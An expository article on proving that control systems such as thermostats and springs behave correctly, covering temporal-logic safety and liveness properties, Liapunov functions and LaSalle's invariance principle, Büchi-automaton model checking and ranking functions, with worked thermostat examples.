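# Model checking and generalised Liapunov methods for verifying control systems

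## Control systems and what it takes to verify their behaviour

A control system is a machine or agent, such as a thermostat, autopilot or mobile robot, whose controller senses what is happening around it and acts in response. Engineers mostly gain confidence in such systems by testing them on a bench or in a simulator. Model checking and Liapunov's method aim for stronger assurance by proving that a mathematical model of the system behaves as it should in every case the model allows. Model checking comes from computer science, and Liapunov's method comes from the study of differential equations. In the 1990s, Ying Zhang and Alan Mackworth at the University of British Columbia combined the two in one set of proof rules for robots and other agents.

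The question behind their work is the title of a technical report. Zhang and Mackworth (1992), in *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?*, split it in two: what is the right thing, and how can anyone guarantee that the robot will do it? In 2001 Mackworth and Zhang, in *Constraint-Based Agents*, turned the answer into a procedure. The answer is yes if the designers can

1. model the agent together with its surroundings, at a suitable level of abstraction,
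2. specify the properties that the behaviour of the whole must have, and
3. verify that the model meets the specification.

A correct proof is of little use if the specification leaves out something its writers cared about. The proof also establishes results about a model, and whether those results hold for a physical robot is a separate, harder question.

In *A Formal Approach to Agent Design* (2003), Mackworth and Zhang argued that modelling and specification need different languages, because a language rich enough for both usually makes both tasks hard. A single language would, however, allow the same formal machinery to be used for designing a controller and checking it. They wrote their models as constraint nets, a notation for networks of interacting components, and their specifications in temporal logic or as automata.

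### A thermostat as a closed loop

Zhang and Mackworth divide a robotic system into three parts. The plant is what is being controlled, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a power station. The controller is the equipment that senses the plant and its surroundings and sends commands to the plant. The environment is whatever else the plant may interact with, such as obstacles or rough ground. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, the furnace is the plant and the room is the environment. Some engineers combine the plant and environment, but Mackworth and Zhang separate them because a controller commands the plant directly and can affect the environment only through the plant. A thermostat, for example, can change the room's temperature only by switching the furnace on or off.

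Write u for the history of commands, x for the history of the plant and y for the history of the environment. Each part of the system then turns histories into a history:

x = P(u, y),  u = C(x, y),  y = E(x)

P, C and E must be causal, meaning that an output may depend on inputs up to the same moment but never on later ones. No single equation determines the behaviour, because the command depends on the room's temperature, the temperature depends on the furnace's heat, and the heat depends on the command. The house's behaviour must satisfy all three equations together. A plant, controller and environment connected in this way form a closed loop.

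The state of a closed loop is the set of quantities that, given the system's rules, determines what can happen next. The thermostat's state is a pair, furnace on or off and temperature, because a room at 20 degrees may be warming or cooling depending on the furnace. *Certifying the LTL Formula p Until q in Hybrid Systems* (2021) represents the state the same way. A trace is one possible history of the system, giving its state at every moment.

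Computer scientists first worked out proofs about traces for systems that move in discrete steps. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, described a discrete system by a set of states, a relation linking each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. He pointed out that this description fits robots, engineering systems and biological systems as well as programs, provided they evolve in discrete steps. The temperature of a cooling room changes continuously, so a differential equation describes it better than a list of steps. The thermostat and the room together make a hybrid system, in which some quantities change continuously and others jump.

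Mackworth and Zhang give the thermostat about the simplest equations it could have. The temperature T rises at a constant rate k while the furnace is on and falls at a constant rate m while it is off:

dT/dt = k (on),  dT/dt = −m (off)

The furnace comes on when the room is more than C degrees below the target and goes off when the room is more than C degrees above it. The natural reading is that it stays as it was between those thresholds. Taking k as positive assumes that the furnace can heat the room faster than the weather cools it.

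A common notation for such systems is the hybrid automaton, a finite diagram of modes with a differential equation attached to each. The thermostat has two modes. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that the notation is so expressive that no algorithm can always decide whether a system can reach a given state, even for simple classes of hybrid automata, such as those whose quantities change at constant rates within each mode. One thermostat is easy to analyse by hand, but larger systems are harder.

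### Why simulation does not prove

A control system such as a thermostat can be checked by running it or simulating a model of it, but a proof can sometimes establish how a system behaves without solving its equations. *Linear Temporal Logic for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2018), for instance, derives guarantees about all solutions from the equations and a suitable auxiliary function, without computing any of the solutions. Zhang and Mackworth remark that most nonlinear systems have no closed-form solution (a formula giving the state at any time directly), so that only simulation can show their global behaviour. Taken literally, this remark understates what their own method can do.

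Simulation is good at finding faults. If the simulated room reaches 26 degrees when the limit is 25, and the simulator computes accurately, one run has shown that the model breaks its specification. A run without a fault shows only that the model met its specification on that run. The starting temperature is a real number, so ten thousand simulated starts leave infinitely many untried between any two neighbours. Extending the result to those starts requires an argument that neighbouring starts behave alike. They often do, but in a hybrid system two close starts can lie on opposite sides of a switching threshold.

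A single starting state can lead to infinitely many traces. In the version of the thermostat in *HyLTL* (2013), the heater may switch on once the room drops below 19 degrees and must switch on before the room falls below 17. It may switch off once the room is above 21 and must switch off before the room rises above 23. The model leaves the exact switching temperatures open to cover a range of real devices, and they can differ from one cycle of heating and cooling to the next. The traces are also infinitely long, so a simulation can cover only a finite part of any one of them.

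Verification can be difficult even when the possibilities are finite. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) considered programs in which several processes run concurrently, each at its own pace. He wrote that their steps can be ordered in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible, and that without a proof, such a program will probably contain subtle errors that cause occasional mysterious failures.

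### Safety and liveness

Lamport also distinguished two kinds of claim that such proofs must establish. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, such as the room going above 25 degrees. A liveness property is a claim that something must happen, such as the room eventually getting within a degree of the target.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the definitions exact eight years later in *Defining Liveness*, which treats a property as a set of traces. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the furnace stays on until the room reaches 19 degrees" combines the safety property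 that the furnace does not go off before the room reaches 19 degrees with the liveness property that the room eventually reaches 19.

Under these definitions, a finite simulation run can refute a safety claim but cannot by itself refute a liveness claim, because the good event might still happen later. A room that has stayed at 12 degrees for a month has not yet violated "eventually reaches 19". One practical reason for engineers to prefer deadlines is that a finite run can show that one was missed. "Reaches 19 within two hours" is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, since a two-hour record is enough to show a violation.

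Safety claims alone make a poor specification, because a system can satisfy them by doing nothing. For example, a furnace that never lights will never overheat the room. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the classic case from programming, in which two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource meets that requirement. Manna and Pnueli saw classifying properties partly as a checklist against such omissions. For each kind of property, the person writing the specification can ask whether the system needs one and whether the specification already includes it.

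Temporal logic expresses such claims compactly. If p is a condition on states, □p ("always p") means that p holds at every moment from now on, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds at some moment from now on. Each operator can be defined from the other, since p eventually holds exactly when it is not true that p always fails. The limit on the room's temperature becomes □(T ≤ 25), and the claim that the room will eventually be warm becomes ◇(T ≥ 19). Manna and Pnueli count the present moment as part of the future, but Zhang and Mackworth's 1992 definitions cover only strictly later moments, so their □p leaves open whether p holds now.

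### Settling near the target and returning to it

The operators become more interesting in combination. Let the error be the distance between the room's temperature and the target, and let ε be the largest error anyone is willing to tolerate. Mackworth and Zhang distinguish two ways in which the thermostat could be correct:

- ◇□(error < ε): from some moment on, the error is always below ε. The room settles near its target.
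- □◇(error < ε): at every moment, a time still lies ahead at which the error is below ε. The room keeps coming back to its target, whatever it does in between.

Manna and Pnueli call these patterns persistence and recurrence. Persistence implies recurrence, because a room that settles never leaves again, which trivially counts as coming back. Recurrence does not imply persistence, as the thermostat shows.

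In this example, the target is 20 degrees and ε is 1 degree. The room warms by 2 degrees an hour with the furnace on and cools by 1 degree an hour with it off. With tight thresholds, where C is half a degree, a room that starts below 19.5 warms until it enters the band from 19.5 to 20.5, and a room that starts above 20.5 cools until it does the same. The temperature then stays in the band, because the furnace switches at each edge and reverses the change. The error is at most half a degree from then on, so the room settles. This argument covers every possible starting temperature, which no number of simulations could do. It works whenever C < ε, the condition that Mackworth and Zhang state for the stronger form of correctness.

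If the thresholds are widened to C = 2 and the room starts at 16 degrees with the furnace on, the room reaches 22 after three hours and the furnace goes off. By hour seven the room has cooled to 18 and the furnace comes on again, and by hour nine it is back at 22. This six-hour cycle then repeats for ever. In each cycle the temperature spends three hours within a degree of the target, two while cooling and one while heating, so □◇(error < 1) holds. It spends the other three hours outside that range, so the error never stays below 1 permanently, and ◇□(error < 1) fails.

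No finite record could have established this difference, because both formulas are liveness properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A log of a thousand hours of swinging between 18 and 22 degrees is compatible with a room that settles in hour 1,001. The model rules this out because its state at hour nine is exactly the same as at hour three, 22 degrees with the furnace just going off. Since the rules determine everything that follows from a state, the temperature must keep repeating the same cycle.

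The right formula depends on the job. Recurrence is weak because it doesn't limit how far the temperature strays or for how long. Swings that grew a degree wider each time would still satisfy it. But persistence can be impossible to achieve. If someone keeps opening a window in winter, the temperature will keep leaving the band under any thermostat, and the best a thermostat can do is bring it back promptly. Mackworth and Zhang chose recurrence for their general definition of a controller that satisfies a constraint.

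### Two traditions of proof

Two traditions offer ways of proving such formulas. Model checking searches the states of a system exhaustively, following every possible step, until it finds a violation or runs out of states. It suits systems with finitely many states, and for continuous quantities it needs some way of handling infinitely many states at once. That is possible in simple cases. *Improving HyLTL model checking of hybrid systems* (2013) reports a check, with the software package PHAVer, that the thermostat with open switching points never turns its heater on at 21 degrees or above and always turns it on eventually once the room falls below 18. Liapunov's method replaces the search with a single quantity, such as the distance from the target or the energy left in a swinging pendulum, and a proof that this quantity must keep falling until the system reaches its goal. The method works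 well with differential equations, and the hard part is finding the quantity. Programmers already had a similar method, since, as Manna and Pnueli explain, proofs of liveness for programs also rest on some measure of the distance still to go.

The method is named after a Russian mathematician whose surname is transliterated into English as either Liapunov or Lyapunov. Lyapunov is now the more common spelling.

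## Liapunov functions and proofs of stability

Aleksandr Liapunov published his method in 1892, in a memoir on the stability of motion. He asked whether a system pushed slightly off course stays close to the course it would otherwise have followed. Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, record that he revised the 1907 French translation himself. They complain that later authors have confused even the basic concepts, partly by citing one another instead of the original. The method lay unused for decades after its publication. According to LaSalle's 1964 symposium paper, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, Soviet researchers rediscovered it in the mid-1940s and had the subject almost to themselves for more than ten years.

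### Stability and asymptotic stability

Suppose a closed loop, including its controller, obeys the differential equation x' = f(x), where x is the state (a list of n numbers) and x' is its rate of change. An equilibrium is a state at which f(x) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. If the system moves in discrete steps, with x(t+1) = f(x(t)), an equilibrium is a state at which f(x) = x. Measuring the state from the equilibrium simplifies the formulas, because the equilibrium is then at the origin and |x| is the distance from it.

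The standard definitions, which Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give for systems that move in steps, read the same way in continuous time:

- The origin is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trace starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it for ever.
- The origin is asymptotically stable if it is stable and δ can also be chosen so that every trace starting within δ converges to the origin.

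The rest position of a weight on a frictionless spring is stable but not asymptotically stable. Let x₁ be the weight's displacement and x₂ its velocity, in units that make the equations x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁. The quantity x₁² + x₂² never changes, so each trace follows a circle centred on the origin. A trace that starts within ε of the origin therefore stays within ε of it, and the definition of stability holds with δ = ε. But if the weight starts away from rest, it swings for ever and its trace never gets closer to the origin.

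Convergence doesn't imply stability either, which is why the second definition asks for both. The LAAS lecture notes *Stability Analysis* treat the two as separate properties for this reason. For example, suppose a point moves round a circle, with its angle θ obeying θ' = 1 − cos θ. (The definitions carry over to curved spaces, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability* sets out.) The point stops only at θ = 0 and always moves in the same direction, so every trace converges to 0. But a point that starts just past 0 has to travel all the way round first, so no choice of δ keeps it close to 0.

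In temporal logic, stability is the safety property that □(|x| < ε) holds for all traces that start close enough. Convergence also requires ◇□(|x| < ε) for every ε > 0. The thermostat with tight thresholds satisfied this persistence pattern for one particular ε.

### Liapunov's theorem

Liapunov's method needs a function V that assigns a number to each state. On some region around the origin, V must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change along a trace follows from the chain rule:

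V'(x) = (∂V/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂V/∂xₙ) fₙ(x)

The right-hand side uses only V and the system's equations, so we can compute V' without solving the equations. The theorem applies to a V with continuous derivatives. If V'(x) ≤ 0 throughout the region, the origin is stable. If V'(x) < 0 everywhere in the region except at the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable. For a system that moves in steps, the change over one step, V(f(x)) − V(x), replaces V'.

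The proof of the first part starts with a tolerance ε and the sphere of radius ε around the origin. V is continuous and positive on this sphere, so it has a minimum α > 0 there. V is also continuous and zero at the origin, so it stays below α in some ball of radius δ < ε around the origin. A trace that starts in this ball starts with V below α. Since V cannot rise along the trace, the trace cannot reach the sphere, where V is at least α, and so it stays within ε of the origin.

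In discrete time, a trace can jump over the sphere without landing on it, possibly to a distant state where V is small again. Bof and colleagues omit this case from their proof, but the theorem still holds. Since f is continuous and leaves the origin fixed, there is a radius ρ < ε such that one step from inside ρ never goes beyond ε. Let α be the smallest value of V on the shell between ρ and ε. A trace that starts inside ρ with V below α can neither land in the shell nor jump over it, so it stays inside ρ.

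The second part needs more than the fact that V keeps falling, because a falling quantity can level off above zero, as 1 + 1/t does. Suppose V levelled off at some c > 0. The trace would then stay at least some distance d > 0 from the origin, since V is below c near the origin. On the shell between radii d and ε, the rate at which V falls is continuous and positive, so it has a minimum γ > 0. V would therefore fall by at least γ per second and drop below zero in finite time, which is impossible. Hence V tends to zero, and the state tends to the origin.

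These claims apply to traces that start nearby. For convergence from every starting state, the conditions must hold everywhere and V must grow without limit as |x| does. Tedrake explains in his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), that the growth condition stops a trace from running off to infinity while V decreases.

Most of the literature is about differential equations. Kalman and Bertram (1960) devoted a companion paper to discrete-time systems, but according to *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017), most textbooks on nonlinear systems still left them out, and one classic textbook covered them only in a few exercises.

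### A spring with friction, and LaSalle's principle

Now add friction to the weight on its spring:

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ − x₂

The obvious candidate for V is the mechanical energy, ½(x₁² + x₂²). Its derivative is x₁x₂ + x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −x₂², which is never positive, so the origin is stable. But friction removes energy only from a moving weight, so the derivative is zero whenever the velocity is zero, including at (1, 0), where the spring is stretched and the weight is momentarily at rest. Liapunov's condition for asymptotic stability therefore fails, even though the weight eventually comes to rest.

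The weight cannot stay at (1, 0), because the spring pulls it back at once and it starts losing energy again. Joseph LaSalle turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem, and *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (LaSalle, 1966) gives a general version. Suppose that no trace leaves a closed, bounded set G, and that V' ≤ 0 on G. Let E be the set of states in G at which V' = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E, meaning that a trace through any state of M lies in M for all time, past and future. Then every trace that starts in G approaches M.

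For the spring, E is the line x₂ = 0. A trace that stays on that line also has x₂' = 0, so −x₁ = 0. M is therefore the origin alone, and the weight comes to rest there. The energy never rises, so any disc centred on the origin can serve as G, and the argument covers every starting state.

A bounded trace must return again and again to the neighbourhood of certain states, which form its limit set. V converges to a single value along the trace, so it has that value at every state of the limit set. A trace that starts in the limit set stays in it, at least when the rules do not change with time. V is constant along such a trace, so V' is zero throughout the limit set. The limit set is therefore an invariant subset of E, and so it lies in M.

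The principle can fail when the rules change with time. In his 1964 paper LaSalle let the friction grow, replacing the friction term −x₂ by −(2 + eᵗ)x₂. The energy still falls whenever the weight moves, and E is the same line, but substitution confirms that x₁ = 1 + e⁻ᵗ is a solution. The friction grows so fast that the weight approaches x₁ = 1 instead of its goal at 0. LaSalle showed that the weight converges to its goal if the friction coefficient stays between two positive constants, so a controller whose behaviour drifts with time needs a bound of this kind before the principle applies.

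### A function that falls everywhere

LaSalle's principle completes the energy argument, but a better choice of V makes the principle unnecessary. LaSalle called one Liapunov function better than another if its set E is smaller. The worst choice is V = 0, which satisfies his definition of a Liapunov function for any system but gives no information, because E is then the whole domain.

For linear systems, x' = Ax with A a matrix, finding a good V is a matter of algebra. Try V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Differentiating gives V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so it is enough to choose a Q for which xᵀQx is positive at every x other than zero, and to solve

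AᵀP + PA = −Q

Liapunov proved in 1892 that if the origin of the linear system ẋ = Ax is asymptotically stable, the equation AᵀP + PA = −Q has a positive definite solution P for every symmetric positive definite Q. He also proved the converse, that if such a P exists for any one of these Q, the origin is asymptotically stable. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) gives this result and its discrete-time counterpart, which uses the equation AᵀPA − P = −Q.

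For the spring, A = [[0, 1], [−1, −1]]. Take Q to be the identity matrix I, and write P = [[a, b], [b, c]]. Multiplying out leaves three equations:

−2b = −1,  a − b − c = 0,  2b − 2c = −1

The solution is b = 0.5, c = 1 and a = 1.5, so P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²

This equals 1.25x₁² + (x₂ + ½x₁)², which is positive everywhere except at the origin. Its derivative is −x₁² − x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Liapunov's theorem therefore proves asymptotic stability without LaSalle's principle. The cross term x₁x₂ makes this possible. At the state (1, 0), the energy is momentarily constant, but the cross term is falling at a rate of 1 because the weight is accelerating back towards the origin.

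The new function also gives a speed. V is never more than about 1.81|x|² and never less than about 0.69|x|², by the eigenvalues of P. Since V' = −|x|², V shrinks at a rate of at least 55% of its current value per second, and it follows that

|x(t)| ≤ 1.62 e^(−0.276t) |x(0)|

The eigenvalues of A show that the swings actually decay as e^(−0.5t), so the bound from the Liapunov function is correct but loose, as such bounds often are.

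### Sublevel sets and the region of attraction

Few systems are linear, but many are nearly linear close to an equilibrium. Bof and colleagues prove that if the linear approximation at the origin is asymptotically stable, its quadratic Liapunov function V is also a Liapunov function for the nonlinear system in some neighbourhood of the origin. The size of that neighbourhood matters in practice, because a robot that recovers from a push of one millimetre may still fall over after one of ten centimetres.

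The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A sublevel set of V, which is the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ, lies inside this region if it is bounded and V' is negative throughout it except at the origin. A trace that starts in such a set can never leave, because V would have to rise above ρ, and so it converges.

Tedrake works through the equation x' = −x + x³. Near zero the cubic term is negligible and the linear approximation is x' = −x, for which the matrix equation gives V = ½x². Along trajectories of the full nonlinear system, V' = −x² + x⁴, which is negative when 0 < |x| < 1. Every sublevel set with ρ below ½ therefore lies in the region of attraction, and together these sets make up the interval between −1 and 1. This interval is exactly the region of attraction, since 1 and −1 are equilibria and the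 state moves away from zero beyond them.

The same V can still be used when the model is somewhat uncertain. If the cubic term is αx³ and α is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, V' is negative for every possible α as long as 0 < |x| < √(2/3), or about 0.82. This uncertainty shrinks the guaranteed region, but the guarantee then covers a whole family of systems.

With two or more variables, the estimated region of attraction is usually smaller than the true one. It isn't enough for V' to be negative at the starting state, because the trace may later enter places where V rises. A whole sublevel set has to fit inside the area where V' is negative. The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipses (or ellipsoids in higher dimensions), but the region of attraction can have many other shapes.

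A Liapunov function may prove convergence from only part of the region of attraction, as a pendulum with friction shows. The pendulum's energy never rises, and it stays constant forever only at the two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing upright. If the pendulum starts with less energy than it has when balancing upright, it can't go over the top, and the only equilibrium it can reach is the hanging one, so by LaSalle's principle it settles there. A pendulum that starts with more energy may swing over the top several times before friction brings it to rest hanging down. Those starting states also belong to the region of attraction, but the energy argument alone does not cover them.

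### Whether a Liapunov function always exists

A failed search for V proves nothing about the system, since a better search might succeed. Converse theorems address the more serious concern that some asymptotically stable systems might have no Liapunov function at all. They start from a stability property and prove that a suitable V exists.

Liapunov's result on linear systems was the first converse theorem. Kellett's survey covers work on the general question over the next seven decades. K. P. Persidskii proved a converse for plain stability, and José Luis Massera proved one for asymptotic stability when the equations are either independent of time or periodic in it. In the summer of 1955, Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera submitted proofs, less than two months apart, that a smooth V exists whenever f is continuous and the origin is asymptotically stable from every starting state, uniformly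 in the starting time. By the end of the 1950s, the question was mostly settled for differential equations where the goal is a single equilibrium.

Kellett warns that if an equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable, there may be no Liapunov function that depends on the state alone, even if the system's equations do not depend on time. A function that also depends on time may be needed.

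Massera's construction shows why these theorems are of so little help in practice. Write φ(τ, x) for the state the system reaches τ seconds after starting at x. His function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ

where α is a function that he chooses so that the integral is finite. V adds up how far from the goal the system will be over its whole future, and it falls along a trace because less and less of that future remains. For the spring, choosing α(s) = s² gives exactly the function 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² found above. But for a nonlinear system, writing down φ means solving the equations, and the whole attraction of Liapunov's method was that nobody had to.

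V. I. Zubov's method has a similar drawback. It characterises the region of attraction exactly, using a function that rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the region's edge, but finding that function requires solving a partial differential equation. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, which proves that good codes exist without supplying one, and values them as a standard against which to measure numerical methods. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, report that there is still no generic way to construct a Liapunov function for a highly nonlinear system.

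### Goals that the classical method leaves out

Everything so far concerns a system that should approach one state and stay there. Some other goals need only a small change to the method. For a robot that should circle a track for ever, V can measure the distance from the track instead of from a point, and Kellett surveys converse theorems for this case. The thermostat with wide thresholds is harder to handle, because any function that measures the distance from its target band must rise again in every cycle.

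Sequences of tasks raise the same difficulty. A function that falls as a delivery robot approaches the first door has to rise when the robot leaves for the second. In Tedrake's example from control engineering, a cart must swing a hanging pole up and balance it. His function for the swing-up is half the squared difference between the pole's energy and the energy it would have when balanced. This function never rises, so LaSalle's principle proves that the pole approaches the set of states with that energy, but most of those states are not upright. A different controller has to take over to balance the pole, and the energy argument doesn't cover the handover.

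The classical theorem also gives no deadline, since convergence "as time goes to infinity" allows any delay. LaSalle thought this a serious defect. In 1964 he suggested that it might be more realistic to replace classical stability with a practical kind, in which the system must get from a given set of starting states to a given target set by time T. His sketch of how to prove this uses a known rate at which the Liapunov function decreases. For example, the bound for the spring shows that a weight starting within distance 1 of the origin is within 0.1 of it after at most 10.1 seconds, and stays there. A Liapunov function can therefore yield a deadline, but only if it comes with a rate of decrease, which the classical theorem does not require.

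Liapunov functions fit discrete decisions least well. A furnace is either on or off, so a derivative cannot describe the change from one to the other, and a controller that switches between two rules can drive a system away from an equilibrium that is stable under each rule separately. Lin and Antsaklis (2014) write in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that control theorists study the stability of such systems, while computer scientists study safety and liveness properties expressed in temporal logic. Lin and Antsaklis found little work that integrated the two sets of methods. They thought this might be because one group works in continuous mathematics and the other in discrete.

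## Model checking and ranking functions

Pnueli describes a discrete system by its states, a successor relation and one or more initial states. Computer scientists call this a transition system. A state may have several successors, so the model can represent a choice that the designer has not made or an event that nobody can predict. In *An introduction to model checking*, Merz also requires every state to have at least one successor. All traces are then infinite, and a system that has stopped repeats its last state for ever.

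### A thermostat with ten states

Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature in whole degrees from 18 to 22. The heater is on or off, which makes ten states, and any of them may be the initial one. In each step the switch acts first: it turns the heater on at 19 or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it alone at 20. The temperature then moves by one degree, up if the heater is on and down if it is off. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater on, the system goes round a cycle of four states:

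20 on → 21 on → 20 off → 19 off → 20 on

In the state "21 on", the room has reached 21 but the switch has not yet reacted. The other six states all lead into this cycle within two steps. The temperature therefore eventually stays between 19 and 21, so every trace satisfies ◇□(19 ≤ T ≤ 21).

Now let the switch act one step late. The temperature moves first, under the old heater setting, and the switch then responds to the temperature from before the move. A step that would take the room below 18 or above 22 leaves it where it is. From the same starting state the cycle now has eight states:

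20 on → 21 on → 22 off → 21 off → 20 off → 19 off → 18 on → 19 on → 20 on

The one-step delay makes the room temperature leave the band twice in every cycle, so ◇□(19 ≤ T ≤ 21), which held without the delay, now fails. The temperature comes back each time, so □◇(19 ≤ T ≤ 21) still holds.

### Searching for a bad cycle

A drawing of ten circles and some arrows is enough to show all this. Model checking finds the same things by a procedure that also works on millions of states. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France proposed it independently in 1981. Until then, verifying a program had mostly meant writing a proof by hand. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that such proofs were too hard to construct for large programs, and that their colleagues first reacted to the new idea with confusion and little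 interest.

For a safety property, the exhaustive search only has to look for a forbidden state. If it searches outwards one step at a time, the first violation it finds is one of the shortest.

A trace violates ◇□(19 ≤ T ≤ 21) if T is outside this range infinitely often, so no single state is itself a violation. A system with finitely many states must eventually revisit one, so if any trace violates the specification, there is also a violating trace that consists of a finite beginning followed by one cycle repeated forever. A program can search for such a trace.

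Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, gave the method that is now standard for formulas built from □ and ◇. It uses a Büchi automaton, a finite diagram that reads a trace state by state while moving between its own locations, some of which count as accepting. It accepts a trace if it can read it in a way that passes through accepting locations infinitely often. The steps are:

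1. Negate the specification, and build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate it.
2. Pair the automaton with the system, so that each combined state records where the system is and where the automaton is, and both move together.
3. Search the pairs for a cycle that is reachable from the start and contains an accepting location.
4. If there is one, drop the automaton's half of each pair and return the path to the cycle and the cycle itself as a counterexample. If there is none, the specification holds.

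For the thermostat, the negation of ◇□(19 ≤ T ≤ 21) is the claim that the temperature is 18 or 22 infinitely often. Two locations are enough, "quiet" and "alarm", with "alarm" accepting. The automaton starts in "quiet". It moves to "alarm" whenever it reads a state at 18 or 22 degrees, and to "quiet" whenever it reads any other. Paired with the late thermostat, it produces this sequence:

(20 on, quiet) → (21 on, quiet) → (22 off, quiet) → (21 off, alarm) → (20 off, quiet) → (19 off, quiet) → (18 on, quiet) → (19 on, alarm) → (20 on, quiet)

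The alarm comes one step after the bad temperature because the automaton reads a state before it moves. Merz describes a search, due to Courcoubetis and colleagues, that finds the cycle with two nested passes. The first pass follows the path until it meets only pairs it has already seen. It then backs up to the last accepting pair, (19 on, alarm), and a second pass looks for a path from that pair back to itself. It finds one after eight steps, and the search returns the eight-state cycle as the counterexample. The search time grows in proportion to the number of pairs and the steps between them, and the program creates pairs only as it reaches them.

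With the punctual switch, the program can reach only two accepting pairs, (19 on, alarm) and (21 off, alarm), and no path leads from either back to itself. The search covers all 12 reachable pairs, out of a possible 20, so finding no cycle through an accepting pair proves that none exists.

Checking □◇(19 ≤ T ≤ 21) on the late thermostat requires a different automaton. The negation is that from some moment on the temperature is always 18 or 22. The automaton must be nondeterministic, because the trace read so far doesn't determine whether that moment has come. At any step it may move to an accepting location, where it can stay only as long as the temperature is 18 or 22. Merz notes that no deterministic Büchi automaton can express this kind of property. The search covers every choice of when to move, and a violation would need a cycle in which every state is at 18 or 22 degrees. The late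 thermostat leaves those temperatures within two steps, so no such cycle exists and the formula holds.

Clarke, whose part of the lecture covers debugging, thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and says that some people use model checkers only to find them. His first model checker did not produce counterexamples. Michael Browne added the feature to a successor in 1984. The eight-state cycle shows why engineers value counterexamples. Designers can see from the step between "21 on" and "22 off" that the delay is the cause, whereas they would have to search for it if the checker only returned "no".

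### Ranking functions

The search rules out a bad cycle by visiting every state. An older method, which Alan Turing used in 1949 and Robert Floyd developed in 1967, shows that a program cannot run forever. It needs no search once someone has found the right quantity.

An ordered set is well-founded if it contains no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers are well-founded because every descending sequence of them ends, but the non-negative real numbers are not, since 1, ½, ¼, … descends forever. A well-ordered set is a well-founded set in which any two elements are comparable. A ranking function, as Urban defines it in *Termination Analysis*, assigns program states values in a well-ordered set so that every step between those states lowers the value. If it covers every state the program can reach, the program must stop.

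A thermostat is not supposed to stop, so the condition needs an adjustment. A state is bad if its temperature is 18 or 22. A rank proves that the room settles in the band if it never rises and if it falls on every step out of a bad state. A trace can then visit bad states only finitely many times, and it stays in the band after the last visit.

In a finite system, an obvious candidate for the rank of a state s is N(s), the largest number of bad states on any path that starts at s, counting s itself if it is bad. Suppose that no cycle contains a bad state. A path can then visit each bad state at most once, since a second visit would close a cycle, so N(s) is finite. If the system can step from s to s′, putting s in front of any path from s′ gives a path from s. Hence N(s) ≥ N(s′), and N(s) ≥ N(s′) + 1 if s is bad, which is what the rank has to satisfy.

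Now suppose that some cycle contains a bad state. A path can go round it any number of times, so N is infinite there. No other rank can work either, because one trip round the cycle would have to both lower the rank and return it to its starting value. A rank therefore exists exactly when there is no bad cycle, so finding a ranking function proves the same property as a model checker's search that finds no bad cycle.

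For the punctual thermostat, N is 1 at 18 and 22 degrees and 0 everywhere else. If the thermostat covers 10 to 30 degrees with the same switching rules, a room at 12 passes through the seven bad temperatures from 12 to 18 before it enters the band, so N is 7. This is also the room's distance from the band in degrees, and N equals that distance at every other temperature too. Counting the bad states still to come therefore gives the quantity a control engineer would try first as a Liapunov function.

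The late thermostat has no such rank, but it has one for the weaker property □◇(19 ≤ T ≤ 21). Here the rank must fall on steps from one bad state to another, but it may change in any way on other steps. One such rank is the number of states in the longest path that stays inside the bad states. It is 2 for "18 off" and "22 on", 1 for "18 on" and "22 off", and 0 for the rest. The rank rises from 0 to 1 each time the room warms from 21 to 22, which is allowed. It therefore works despite the endless swings that prevented the distance from the target band from being a Liapunov function.

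Vardi (1987) turned this connection into a general principle in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*. To verify a program P, one writes a second program that reads P's trace and runs for ever only if the trace is incorrect. P is correct exactly when the combination of the two terminates, so almost any specification can be verified by proving termination. Vardi (1996) states the corresponding condition for ranks in *Rank Predicates vs. Progress Measures in Concurrent-Program Verification*. P is correct exactly when the same pairs of program state and automaton location that the model checker explores can be given ranks that never rise and that fall on every step out of an accepting location.

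This theorem covers programs with infinitely many states, for which natural numbers are not always enough as ranks. For example, a machine might wait for someone to type in a natural number and then count down from it. Every run ends, but before the number arrives there is no limit on how many steps may remain, so no natural number is large enough to be the rank. Vardi uses the ordinals, which continue past the natural numbers. The waiting machine can have rank ω, the first ordinal larger than every natural number.

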